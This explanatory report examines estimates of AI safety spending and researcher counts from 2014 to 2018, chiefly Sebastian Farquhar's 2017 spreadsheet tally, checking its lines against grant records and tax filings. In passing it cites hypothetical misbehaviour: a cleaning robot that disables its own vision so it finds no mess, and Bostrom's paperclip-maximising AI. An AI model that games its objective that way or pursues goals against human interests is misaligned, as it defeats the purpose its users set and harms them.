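# Estimates of total AI safety funding and staffing from 2014 to 2018

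## What was being counted, and who wanted a total?

AI safety, in the narrow sense, is work by people who say they aim to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI systems more capable than humans cause human extinction or the end of civilisation. Between 2014 and 2018 a few people tried to total the world's yearly spending on this work and count its full-time researchers. Their spending totals range from under $2 million in 2014 to a forecast of about $10 million for 2017, and their counts of full-time researchers are well under a hundred. Sebastian Farquhar compiled the most detailed set, the 2017 tally, and explained it in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017).

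### A definition by purpose

Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He included a project if it described itself as focused on AI safety or if people in the field told him it was. If an organisation also did other work, he estimated the relevant share from its mix of projects. He left out near-term AI policy, as well as research on verification, control, auditing and transparency by people who did it for other reasons. He did this partly because the relevance of work in mainstream computer science is hard to judge and its budgets are hard to get.

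Research outside this boundary can look very similar to research inside it. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists verification among both its short-term and its long-term priorities. The short-term priorities, which also include liability for self-driving cars and the effect of automation on jobs, cover proofs that a program obeys a formal specification. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that gives a strong guarantee against crashes. The long-term priorities include verifying systems that rewrite themselves, perhaps many times. This is difficult with the usual methods because Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of using one formal system to establish the reliability of another like it. The 2017 tally includes the full salary of a logician who studies self-rewriting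 systems because she fears a catastrophe, but nothing for an engineer who proves a kernel correct.

Robustness, the ability of a system to cope with conditions unlike those of its training, is also a borderline case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates five research problems with an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The paper calls such unintended and harmful behaviour "accidents", and says that discussing accidents does not require invoking superintelligence and could suffer from it. It describes the academics and non-profits worried about superintelligence as a separate "futurist community". Farquhar nevertheless treated the "Concrete Problems" agenda as part of the field. Whether a paper counts therefore depends on its author's reasons rather than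 its subject, and an outsider can check those reasons only by asking. The total would include a researcher who relabelled an old project to win a grant, even if the work had not changed.

Some researchers reject the narrow sense of "AI safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying the term to existential risk excludes people who do safety work for other reasons and provokes resistance to safety measures among those who doubt the risk. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research up to November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 out of nearly 2,800. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, an old concern of reliability engineering. Their objection to the term is fair, and nobody should read the totals for 2014 to 2018 as all the world's spending on dependable AI. But it weakens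 the totals themselves less, because the people who wanted them were asking how much deliberate effort went into addressing one particular risk.

Within the narrow sense, the estimates separate technical research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, from AI strategy, which studies how institutions and governments should handle advanced AI. The split follows two kinds of danger that *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017) distinguishes: AI systems might not reliably do what people want, and powerful actors might respond badly to the arrival of such systems.

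### The organisations

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded by the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported in September 2016. It funded AI safety and is also a source for this section, because its staff surveyed the field in 2015, before giving it much money. The survey, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists five non-profit or academic institutes but gives a budget or revenue figure for only two.

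The two oldest organizations are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. Its research relies more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning research does. FHI, a research group at the University of Oxford that has since closed, was founded in 2005 and directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied large questions about humanity's future, including AI, so only part of its budget belongs in a total for AI safety.

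The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a Boston non-profit that began in 2014, led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and run by volunteers. It matters to the counts mainly because Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 to pass on to researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley is led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. It announced its launch grant from Open Philanthropy in August 2016 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016).

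Three companies' laboratories also recur: DeepMind, a London firm that Google owns; Google Brain, then a separate research group inside Google; and OpenAI, which started as a non-profit. Each had a few people working on safety and many more working to make AI more capable. Only the laboratories' spending on safety belongs in the totals, and none of them published that figure. Farquhar estimated it by talking to some of the researchers and to people outside the firms.

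### From *Superintelligence* to "Concrete Problems"

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, the blogger Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining in mid-2014 that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI. Yudkowsky was overstating it a little, since Farquhar found that year's work split about evenly between MIRI and FHI. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI might pass quickly from human-level ability to something far beyond it, and that the result could be a very powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. In one of Bostrom's examples, a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. Peter thought the book made more people willing to voice concern about AI, because it looked academic and neutral enough to cite, while MIRI's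 similar arguments had not. Farquhar also dated the field's quick growth from the book.

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The agenda was mixed, according to the programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and other sessions covered the labour market and the law of self-driving cars. DeepMind's founders sat on the organising committee.

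The meeting produced an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people signed it. The number of signatures is a poor guide to the size of the field in the narrow sense, because Open Philanthropy could not tell how many signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI was a problem worth researching.

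OpenAI followed on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in May 2016, and "Concrete Problems" appeared on 22 June, written by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Olah (2016), wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative and that the concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. Peter reported that by the end of that year, a talk from MIRI could be hard to tell from one by a speaker with mainstream AI affiliations. This was good for the field, but it made the AI safety community harder to distinguish from ordinary machine learning, and therefore harder to count, just as Farquhar was starting to do so.

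### Money promised, money spent, and people

Estimates of a laboratory's funding in a given year can differ widely depending on whether one counts grant commitments, the money promised on a given date, or spending, the money used for that year's work. Suppose that in October 2015 a foundation promises a university laboratory $900,000. The money takes months to arrive, so the laboratory spends nothing that year, then $200,000 in 2016, $300,000 in 2017 and $400,000 in 2018. A count of commitments puts all $900,000 in 2015 and nothing in later years, which looks like a boom and then a collapse, even though the laboratory's spending grew each year.

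Suppose that a full-time researcher, a professor who gives a quarter of her time and two students who each give half of theirs work on safety there in 2016. The headcount is four, but the laboratory has 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.25 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. If the full-time researcher had started at the beginning of October, she would have contributed only 0.25 FTE to the year's work, but a snapshot taken on 31 December would still count her as 1 FTE.

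The gap between promises and spending was large. OpenAI (2015) announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years, and that fraction would pay for all kinds of AI research, including safety. CHAI's grant was about $5.55 million over five years, whereas Russell told Open Philanthropy that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. Farquhar tried to record money when the work took place, which suits estimates of activity in a given year, but estimating how much donors were willing to give requires counting commitments.

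### Why anyone wanted a total

Funders had the most direct use for a total. Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem already receives. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2016 blog post that shares its title with the earlier survey, Holden Karnofsky wrote that his staff had tried to map all the relevant researchers, funders and institutions, partly to avoid duplicating others' grants. He judged the cause highly neglected, especially by philanthropists, but he had some doubt because several rich AI laboratories had expressed interest in the problem and might end up covering everything a foundation could fund. A total for one year cannot settle that doubt because it concerns what others will do later.

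Career advisers needed the same information for people deciding where to work. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers with a large social benefit, called work on superintelligent machines mostly neglected because total funding was "well under $10 million a year". This reasoning relies on diminishing returns, since people tend to take the best opportunities first and leave less for newcomers to a crowded field to do. One more researcher also enlarges a field of 50 by 2%, but a field of 5,000 by only 0.02%.

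*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out 80,000 Hours' method for scoring how neglected a problem is. A problem that receives $10 million a year, or has 100 full-time staff, scores 8. One with $1 million or 10 staff scores 10, and every further tenfold drop in resources adds two points. A total that is wrong by a factor of two changes the score by only about 0.6, so a rough estimate is good enough for ranking AI safety against, say, global health, which receives about $300 billion a year.

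The same framework offers the best defence of a narrow count. 80,000 Hours usually scores only "direct effort", by groups that consciously work on the problem, and leaves out "indirect effort", by people who help by accident. It accounts for indirect effort under solvability instead, because doubling the direct effort will achieve less if mainstream computer scientists are already solving much of the problem. The defence holds only if that adjustment is made. Anyone who uses the narrow total and forgets the verification and robustness research outside it will overrate what a newcomer can add. 80,000 Hours also warns that a narrowly drawn problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and that the problem must be defined the same way when measuring its size and the resources devoted to it.

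Farquhar himself wrote for people already in the field, whose impression of its make-up shaped what they chose to fund. He wanted to show them where they might have blind spots. For that purpose, the split between technical research and strategy matters more than the total. He measured money because it is somewhat more objective than the alternatives and easier to assess, but he granted that the types of output or the distribution of people might matter more.

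People who tried to estimate the value of extra work needed the most accurate totals. They estimated the benefit of the whole field's work and divided it by the total number of dollars or researchers to get an average. They then used an assumption about diminishing returns to convert that average into the benefit of one more dollar or researcher. An error of a factor of two, harmless in less demanding uses, matters here because halving the total doubles the estimated value of each dollar.

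## How did the most detailed tally reach its totals for 2014 to 2017?

Farquhar estimated global AI safety spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The totals come from a 45-line spreadsheet. Each line names an organisation or project, assigns it to a field of work, gives its budget for each of the four years and notes where the budget came from. A year's total is the sum of its column, so it depends on which organisations and projects Farquhar included and what he entered when an organisation had published no budget.

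He worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit in Oxford, which published the tally on 1 February 2017. He revised it six days later after comments from his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. AI Impacts republished it on 20 February.

### Which work got a line

The grants that the Future of Life Institute made in 2015, mostly with Musk's money, show how Farquhar applied his rule of counting work by its stated purpose. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists all 37 grants with their amounts, and 34 of them are in the spreadsheet. The other three, worth about $323,000 in total, went to Peter Asaro for a study of how to regulate autonomous artificial agents, to Heather Roff for work on autonomous weapons, and to Moshe Vardi for a project on AI and the future of work. All three deal with near-term policy, which Farquhar said he left out.

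However, the line between near-term and long-term work was not sharp. The spreadsheet includes Michael Webb's project on the transition to an economy with AI and Michael Wellman's on the threat that AI poses to the financial system. Farquhar also included two technical projects on verification. The Stanford project set out to write programs that draw conclusions from probabilities and to prove that the programs obey the laws of probability, according to *$11M AI safety research program launched*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Carnegie Mellon University project aimed at faster verification of physical machines controlled by AI. Since Farquhar otherwise left verification out, it seems that in practice an FLI grant was enough for a technical project to count as AI safety.

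Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, and a reader of the CEA version asked him which ones. The spreadsheet has 45 lines but only about 33 distinct names, because several universities appear more than once.

The spreadsheet has no column for the shares that Farquhar assigned to organisations working only partly on AI safety, so a reader can only infer them by comparing each entry with the organisation's total budget. Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey put FHI's annual budget at about $1 million, and Farquhar entered $0.80 million for 2014, which implies a share of roughly four fifths. The share for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new institute led from Cambridge, is harder to infer. When its funding was announced, the Future of Life Institute reported that it had just over $15 million for ten years, or about $1.5 million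 a year, and a broader remit than catastrophic risk. Farquhar entered $0.05 million for 2016 and $0.50 million for 2017, which could reflect a small share of a full annual budget or a large share of a much smaller initial budget.

### How each line got its figure

MIRI was the simplest case because it published its budget. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2016) gave $950,000 for 2014, $1.65 million for 2015 and about $1.75 million for 2016, and estimated $2 million to $2.2 million for 2017. Farquhar copied the first three figures and used the bottom of the range for 2017. He also listed two FLI grants to MIRI separately: $250,000 for its research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, then a MIRI project. AI Impacts had its own pool of money, but MIRI mentioned the last instalment of its FLI funding when it set out its expected income, so the tally may count the research grant twice.

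For the companies, which published no such figures, Farquhar estimated how many researchers' worth of time went into AI safety and multiplied by $300,000, his loose guess at what a company paid per researcher once overheads and computing were included:

company spending = full-time equivalents × $300,000

For 2016 he assumed half a researcher at Google Brain, which gives $0.15 million at his figure of $300,000 per researcher. For OpenAI he assumed one person full time and half of another's time, which gives $0.45 million. For DeepMind he noted one established researcher and three new hires, and entered $1.0 million, which corresponds to 3.3 researchers. The three companies together come to $1.6 million, or 5.3 researchers. If the true cost per researcher was $400,000, the 2016 total would be about $0.53 million higher.

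Two of these entries are hard to reconcile with dates that Farquhar or others gave. He noted that most of DeepMind's new hires arrived right at the end of 2016, yet his entry for DeepMind is close to a full year's cost for all of them. He also entered $0.15 million for OpenAI in 2015, although OpenAI didn't launch until that December.

Farquhar warned that the high cost of company researchers could make the field appear to grow faster than it did. Several people had moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised the total even if they carried on with the same work. The increase depends on where they came from. Paul Christiano's $50,000 FLI grant at Berkeley adds $18,500 to the 2016 column, whereas a company researcher employed for the whole year adds $300,000. A move from MIRI would make much less difference, because MIRI's $1.75 million budget comes to $250,000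 for each of its seven technical research staff, including overhead.

### The schedule for FLI's grants

FLI announced its grants in July 2015 and planned to fund the teams for up to three years. To count spending rather than commitments, Farquhar had to estimate how much of each grant the recipients spent each year. He applied one schedule to all the smaller grants: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. He said the schedule came from aggregate data and would be wrong for individual grants, and that he had set the spending slightly later because money usually takes several months to pass through a university's administration.

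Farquhar did not say which aggregate data he used, but figures in FLI's annual report are a likely source of the 37%. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, and 89% of that, about $2.6 million, went to the research teams, mostly as first instalments. The $2.6 million is 37% of the roughly $7 million FLI had awarded. Farquhar may have moved this share from 2015 to 2016 to allow for the delay. FLI expected most of the projects to start by September 2015, so some teams were probably spending money earlier than the schedule assumes.

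The grant to CEA shows the method at work. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, gives the amount as $119,670 and describes a project to model the trade-offs between kinds of AI safety research, such as work aimed at systems that might arrive soon and work aimed at systems decades away. The schedule divides the money as follows:

- 2015: nothing
- 2016: 0.37 × $119,670 = $44,278
- 2017: 0.31 × $119,670 = $37,098
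- later: 0.32 × $119,670 = $38,294

The spreadsheet, which gives amounts in millions of dollars to two decimal places, shows this line as 0.04 in both 2016 and 2017. Farquhar classed it as AI strategy. It may well include the cost of the tally itself, since he thanked FLI for funding the research project behind his work, and Kumar's account of this grant presents Farquhar's analysis alongside Cotton-Barratt's.

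The same calculation applies to 33 grants worth $4.88 million in all. It assigns about $1.81 million to 2016, $1.51 million to 2017, and $1.56 million to later years. These grants make up more than a quarter of the 2016 total and, because the schedule assigns nothing to 2015, over half of the increase from 2015 to 2016.

FLI's largest grant did not follow the schedule. The grant provided $1.5 million to the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, according to Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Farquhar entered $0.13 million for 2015 and $0.50 million for each of the next two years. Spreading the grant evenly over three years from October 2015 gives these figures, since three months at $0.50 million a year is $0.125 million. The standard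 schedule would have given nothing in 2015, $0.56 million in 2016 and $0.47 million in 2017, so the choice makes little difference to the totals.

The centre's money had passed from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI to the universities. To avoid counting it more than once, Farquhar recorded it only where the work took place and listed the centre as an FHI project. He warned that he might have missed other cases of double counting because regranting was so common in the field.

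The tally seems to have mistakenly applied the grant schedule to FLI's own spending on outreach and conferences. In 2015, FLI spent 3% of its $2.9 million on outreach (about $87,000) and 5% on conferences (about $145,000). The spreadsheet shows nothing for either in 2015, and its figures for 2016 and 2017 match 37% and 31% of those sums, even though FLI had already spent the money, much of it on the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015.

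### New university centres

By early 2017, universities had announced large sums for new centres, but the centres had spent very little, so Farquhar had to guess how quickly they would hire. The launch grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) averages about $1.1 million a year over five years, and funding from other sources would raise its possible budget further. Yet he entered only $0.05 million for CHAI in 2016 and $0.50 million in 2017. He explained that slow hiring at the new centres would limit total spending, but he had not interviewed the centres to check his guesses.

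Carnegie Mellon's line is based on an endowment gift. The law firm K&L Gates gave the university $10 million for ethics and computational technologies, to pay for professorships, doctoral fellowships, a conference and student awards, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $10 Million From K&L Gates To Study Ethical Issues* (2016). A university spends only part of an endowment each year. Farquhar's $0.50 million for 2017 is 5% of the gift, a typical annual spending rate, which suggests that he counted all the expected income as AI safety funding, although the gift's stated purpose was much wider than existential risk.

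### Adding up the lines

The table groups the 45 lines by organisation and gives amounts in millions of dollars. The row for smaller FLI grants combines 32 lines, including the one for CEA. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on avoiding cognitive biases, has its own row because Farquhar treated it differently in 2017.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
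| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| FHI, without the Strategic AI Research Centre | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Strategic AI Research Centre | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepMind | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Google Brain | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 32 smaller FLI grants | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| CFAR | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| CHAI | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
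| Carnegie Mellon ethics endowment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| FLI's own outreach and conferences | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Global Politics of AI group, Yale | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| **Sum of the lines** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.54** | **10.07** |
| **Total that Farquhar published** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **10.5** |

The 2014 total consists of MIRI's $0.95 million and FHI's $0.80 million. The total rose by $1.53 million in 2015. MIRI's budget grew by $0.70 million, the three companies were counted for the first time and added a combined $0.70 million, and the Strategic AI Research Centre accounted for the rest.

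The six largest lines (the first six rows of the table) made up 70% of the 2016 total. The 32 smaller grants were together as large as the MIRI line, but averaged about $55,000 each for the year. The largest, to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, contributed $127,000, and the smallest, to Kaj Sotala at Theiss Research, $7,400. The sum of the lines differs from the published 2016 total by $0.02 million because of rounding. Applying the schedule to the exact grant amounts gives $6.56 million.

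For 2017, the lines add up to $10.07 million, about $0.43 million less than the headline forecast of $10.5 million, and this difference is too large for rounding to explain. The CEA version also has a table of spending by field, which gives an even lower total for 2017, $9.09 million. Most of the difference between that figure and the headline comes from CFAR. Farquhar had no 2017 budget for CFAR, so the table marks its entry as still to be determined. The lines add up to $9.09 million if CFAR's only spending is 31% of its FLI grant, or about $35,000. In the charts showing the distribution of spending, he assumed instead that CFAR would spend $1 million.

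Replacing the $35,000 with $1 million brings the total to about $10.05 million. CFAR would have had to spend a little over $1.4 million for the total to reach the headline figure of $10.5 million. Farquhar said that $1 million was probably too low, but he gave no higher figure. The headline figure may come from an earlier draft of the spreadsheet. A forecast based on the spreadsheet's lines would be $10.1 million. The 4% gap is small compared with the uncertainty in a column that Farquhar called "a very loose guess".

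The forecast does not include some funding that Farquhar knew about: a centre that the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio was setting up, FLI's next round of grants, and a $27 million centre that the MIT Media Lab had just announced without detailed plans. Farquhar made no estimate for 2018, noting only that the existing academic grants to FLI's recipients and to FHI would end that year, which could cause a sudden drop in funding unless new grants replaced them.

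### Technical research and strategy

Farquhar also sorted the lines by type of work. The spreadsheet gives the following split, again in millions of dollars:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| of which non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| of which companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| of which universities | 0 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
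| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

In 2016, 71% of the money went to technical research and 23% to strategy. MIRI, including its FLI research grant, accounted for about 40% of the technical spending. University research covered many more topics, but FLI's grants funded all of the $1.21 million that universities spent on technical work except CHAI's $0.05 million.

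The table in the CEA version swaps the ethics and outreach rows, so it wrongly shows outreach rising from $0.17 million to $1.10 million in 2017 and ethics falling slightly from $0.19 million to $0.16 million. In the spreadsheet, the $1.10 million is for ethics, and almost all of it is forecast spending by the Cambridge centre and Carnegie Mellon. Farquhar's commentary is consistent with the spreadsheet, since he wrote that there was little focused outreach and that organisations avoided it for fear of framing the issues badly.

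Farquhar assigned each line to a single field based on grant abstracts and project websites, and he sometimes put similar projects in different fields. A $200,000 grant to Duke University for building ethics into AI systems is under ethics, but a grant of the same size to the University of Washington for "computational ethics" in planning is under technical research. He gave both the same subfield, "value loading" (how to give an AI system the right values). Moving either grant would change a field's total for 2016 by only $0.07 million.

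FHI matters more because all of its money is counted as strategy. MIRI's main line is entirely technical. Farquhar acknowledged that FHI did some technical work, and *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, among the Strategic AI Research Centre's publications. FHI and the centre together supplied $1.20 million of the $1.50 million for strategy in 2016, so the true figure for strategy could be noticeably lower.

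Farquhar used the split to argue that non-technical work had not kept up with the rest of the field, and he suggested a doctoral or master's programme to train people for it. He wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but in his own figures they rose from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, an increase of 61%. Strategy's share of all spending did fall, from 46% in 2014 to 28% in 2015 and 23% in 2016.

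### Published budgets, conversations and guesses

The notes beside each line show which figures an outsider can check and which rest on Farquhar's word. For 2016, $1.75 million (27% of the total) comes from MIRI's published budget. Another $2.37 million (36%) comes from amounts that FLI published for its grants or its own spending, which Farquhar spread over several years. The Cambridge and Berkeley centres add $0.10 million. Farquhar cited announcements of their funding but estimated the year's spending himself.

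No public document supports the remaining $2.32 million, or 35%. Farquhar gave "Conversation" as the source for FHI's budget and "Guess" for the Global Politics of AI group. He cited informal conversations for Google Brain, and his note on OpenAI's staff ends in a question mark. He called the DeepMind figure a loose estimate.

An error in Farquhar's schedule for the FLI grants would put some money in the wrong year without changing the grants' total, but if he misjudged the number of safety researchers at DeepMind, he may have counted money that was never spent. The figures for 2015 are more exposed to this second kind of error than those for 2016, because $1.50 million of the $3.28 million for 2015 came from the estimates for FHI and the companies.

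A later document gives some support to the FHI figure. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy reported that FHI's revenues and expenses were each around £1 million a year, or a little over $1.2 million at the time. Farquhar's figures for FHI and the Strategic AI Research Centre add up to $1.20 million for 2016. The two amounts are close, but they would leave almost nothing for FHI's work on subjects other than AI, and part of the centre's money went to Cambridge. His forecast for 2017 was $1.80 million, 50% more than in 2016.

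The forecast as a whole relied more on guesswork. The estimates for FHI, the companies, the Yale group and CFAR come to $4.50 million, or 45% of the 2017 column. Farquhar entered $1 million for CFAR that year, citing the Open Philanthropy page now titled *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, which records a grant of $1,035,000 over two years, or about half that amount per year. CFAR's own spending of $920,000 in 2015 is closer to his figure, but he entered nothing for CFAR in the 2015 column.

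## How accurate and how complete was that tally?

MIRI, FHI, FLI and the recipients of FLI's grants account for about 73% of the tally's total for 2016, and outsiders can check most of that against the organisations' own records. The three companies account for another 24%, but no record of their safety spending exists to check it against. The tally also leaves out research that academics did for other reasons, and that research could have cost more than everything Farquhar counted.

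### The organisations' own records

US charities report their revenue and expenses to the tax authorities every year, and the news organisation ProPublica publishes the figures. FHI was part of Oxford University and did not file these reports, so there is less evidence about it. The table compares the tally with what the organisations reported, in millions of dollars.

| | Tally | Reported | What the reported figure covers |
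|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 | 0.95 | 0.95 | All expenses |
| MIRI, 2015 | 1.65 | 1.65 | All expenses |
| MIRI, 2016 | 1.86 | 1.76 | All expenses |
| MIRI, 2017 (forecast) | 2.09 | 2.12 | All expenses |
| FHI, 2014 | 0.80 | about 1.0 | Whole budget for 2013 |
| FHI, 2016 | 1.20 | about 1.35 | Yearly expenses of about £1 million, as of early 2017 |
| FLI's grants, 2015 | 0.13 | 2.58 | Payments to research teams |
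| FLI's grants, 2016 | 2.31 | 2.18 | Payments to research teams |
| FLI's outreach and conferences, 2015 | 0 | 0.23 | Spending on all topics |
| FLI's outreach and conferences, 2016 | 0.08 | 0.34 | Spending on all topics |
| FLI, 2017 (forecast) | 2.08 | 1.95 | All expenses, including grants |

The rows for 2016 and 2017 overlap, because MIRI's figures include the two FLI grants that Farquhar listed separately.

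Farquhar's main entry for MIRI closely matches its tax filings. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives expenses of $947,787 for 2014, $1,652,563 for 2015 and $1,764,736 for 2016, all within 1% of the budgets he copied. The match is weak evidence of his skill at estimating, since MIRI already knew its spending for the first two years and was most of the way through the third. Only the $2 million for 2017 was a real forecast, and MIRI spent 6% more than that.

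The filings also show that Farquhar counted FLI's grants to MIRI twice. The two grants add about $111,000 to his 2016 column, on top of the $1.75 million in MIRI's main line. MIRI spent only about $15,000 more than $1.75 million that year, so his 2016 total for MIRI is about $96,000 too high, or 1.5% of the field's total. In 2017 the same double counting offset most of the error from his low forecast.

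### Revenue, budgets and spending

Open Philanthropy's 2015 survey of the field gives different figures for the same organisations. It lists a budget of about $1 million for FHI in 2013 and revenue of $1,237,557 for MIRI in 2014. Added together, these come to $2.24 million, 28% more than the tally's $1.75 million for 2014. About $0.29 million of the difference comes from using MIRI's income instead of its spending, and $0.20 million from using FHI's whole budget instead of the part Farquhar assigned to AI.

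The survey's word "revenue" is slightly wrong. MIRI's tax filing for 2014 shows contributions of $1,237,556, a dollar less than the survey's figure, but total revenue of only $1,127,845, because MIRI lost $129,329 on assets it sold. Someone compiling a total could therefore count $1.24 million in gifts, $1.13 million in revenue or $0.95 million in expenses for MIRI in 2014, but only the expenses measure the work done that year.

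The gap between MIRI's revenue and spending became much larger in 2017, when it received $5.94 million and spent $2.12 million. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) attributes the organization's best fundraising year to Open Philanthropy and to donors who had profited from the cryptocurrency boom. A tally that used revenue would have put the field's 2017 total about $3.9 million above Farquhar's forecast, although the extra money paid for no work that year. According to Open Philanthropy, FHI similarly planned to put £1 million of a 2017 grant into its reserves and use the rest for new junior staff.

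Budgets differ from spending because organisations make them in advance, sometimes on hopeful assumptions. In *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, Gaensbauer (2016) reported that MIRI's planned budget for 2016 was $1,825,000 and that its director had plans for using up to $6 million. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI that year, it recorded projected expenses of $1.8 million to $2 million. MIRI actually spent $1.76 million. The $6 million was an estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, so it does not belong in any total of spending.

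Gaensbauer also gave a range of $5 million to $10 million for the whole field in 2015, far above the tally's $3.28 million. The two are compatible because he was estimating the funding that the field received. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded $7.1 million that year, though most of its awards paid for work in later years. Adding MIRI's revenue of $1.66 million and FHI's last published budget of about $1 million brings the total to nearly $10 million, with some of FLI's money counted twice.

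### How much of FHI's budget went to AI?

Farquhar took FHI's figures from a conversation, and they can be roughly checked against the institute's funding history. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) lists the main sources of income. The Oxford Martin School gave £1.2 million for a programme on future technology from 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The reinsurance company Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on whether insurers' use of the same catastrophe models creates a risk to the whole industry.

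If FHI spent each of these sums evenly, its income from them in 2014 was £400,000 + £75,000 + £225,000 = £700,000, or about $1.16 million at that year's exchange rate. Without Amlin's money the figure is £475,000, or $0.78 million, which is close to Farquhar's $0.80 million. But the Martin School's programme also produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's study of how many jobs automation might replace, a near-term question of the kind Farquhar left out elsewhere. His figure for 2014 is therefore plausible only if nearly all of FHI's work outside insurance counted as AI safety, and it is more likely to be too high than too low.

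By 2016 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did much more work on AI, but its other research had grown too. Its *Annual Review 2016* lists biotechnology safety as one of four core areas. It also describes a paper on why humans have seen no sign of aliens, a workshop on manufacturing with atomic precision, and two appointments to start an institute for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The review reports that FHI had about 24 people, including support staff and research associates, and £1.4 million in new pledges for the year, but it gives no figure for spending.

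The tally's $1.20 million would be 89% of FHI's yearly expenses at the average 2016 exchange rate, a high share for an institute with those other interests. If two thirds of FHI's work concerned AI, the figure should be $0.90 million. The true share is unknown, and some of the Strategic AI Research Centre's money went to Cambridge, so the correction could be smaller.

The tally also lists a grant to Owain Evans under the University of Oxford, though he was an FHI research fellow. The grant was for research on inferring human values. If the person who gave Farquhar FHI's budget included this grant, Farquhar counted another $84,000 twice in 2016.

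### When did FLI's grantees spend their money?

The largest mismatch in the table is in timing. FLI paid its research teams about $2.58 million in 2015, but the tally includes only $0.13 million of spending from FLI grants that year. In 2016, according to its *2016 Annual Report*, FLI spent $2.6 million, of which 84%, or $2.18 million, went to research. FLI had therefore paid out about $4.76 million by the end of 2016, but under Farquhar's schedule the recipients had spent only about half of that.

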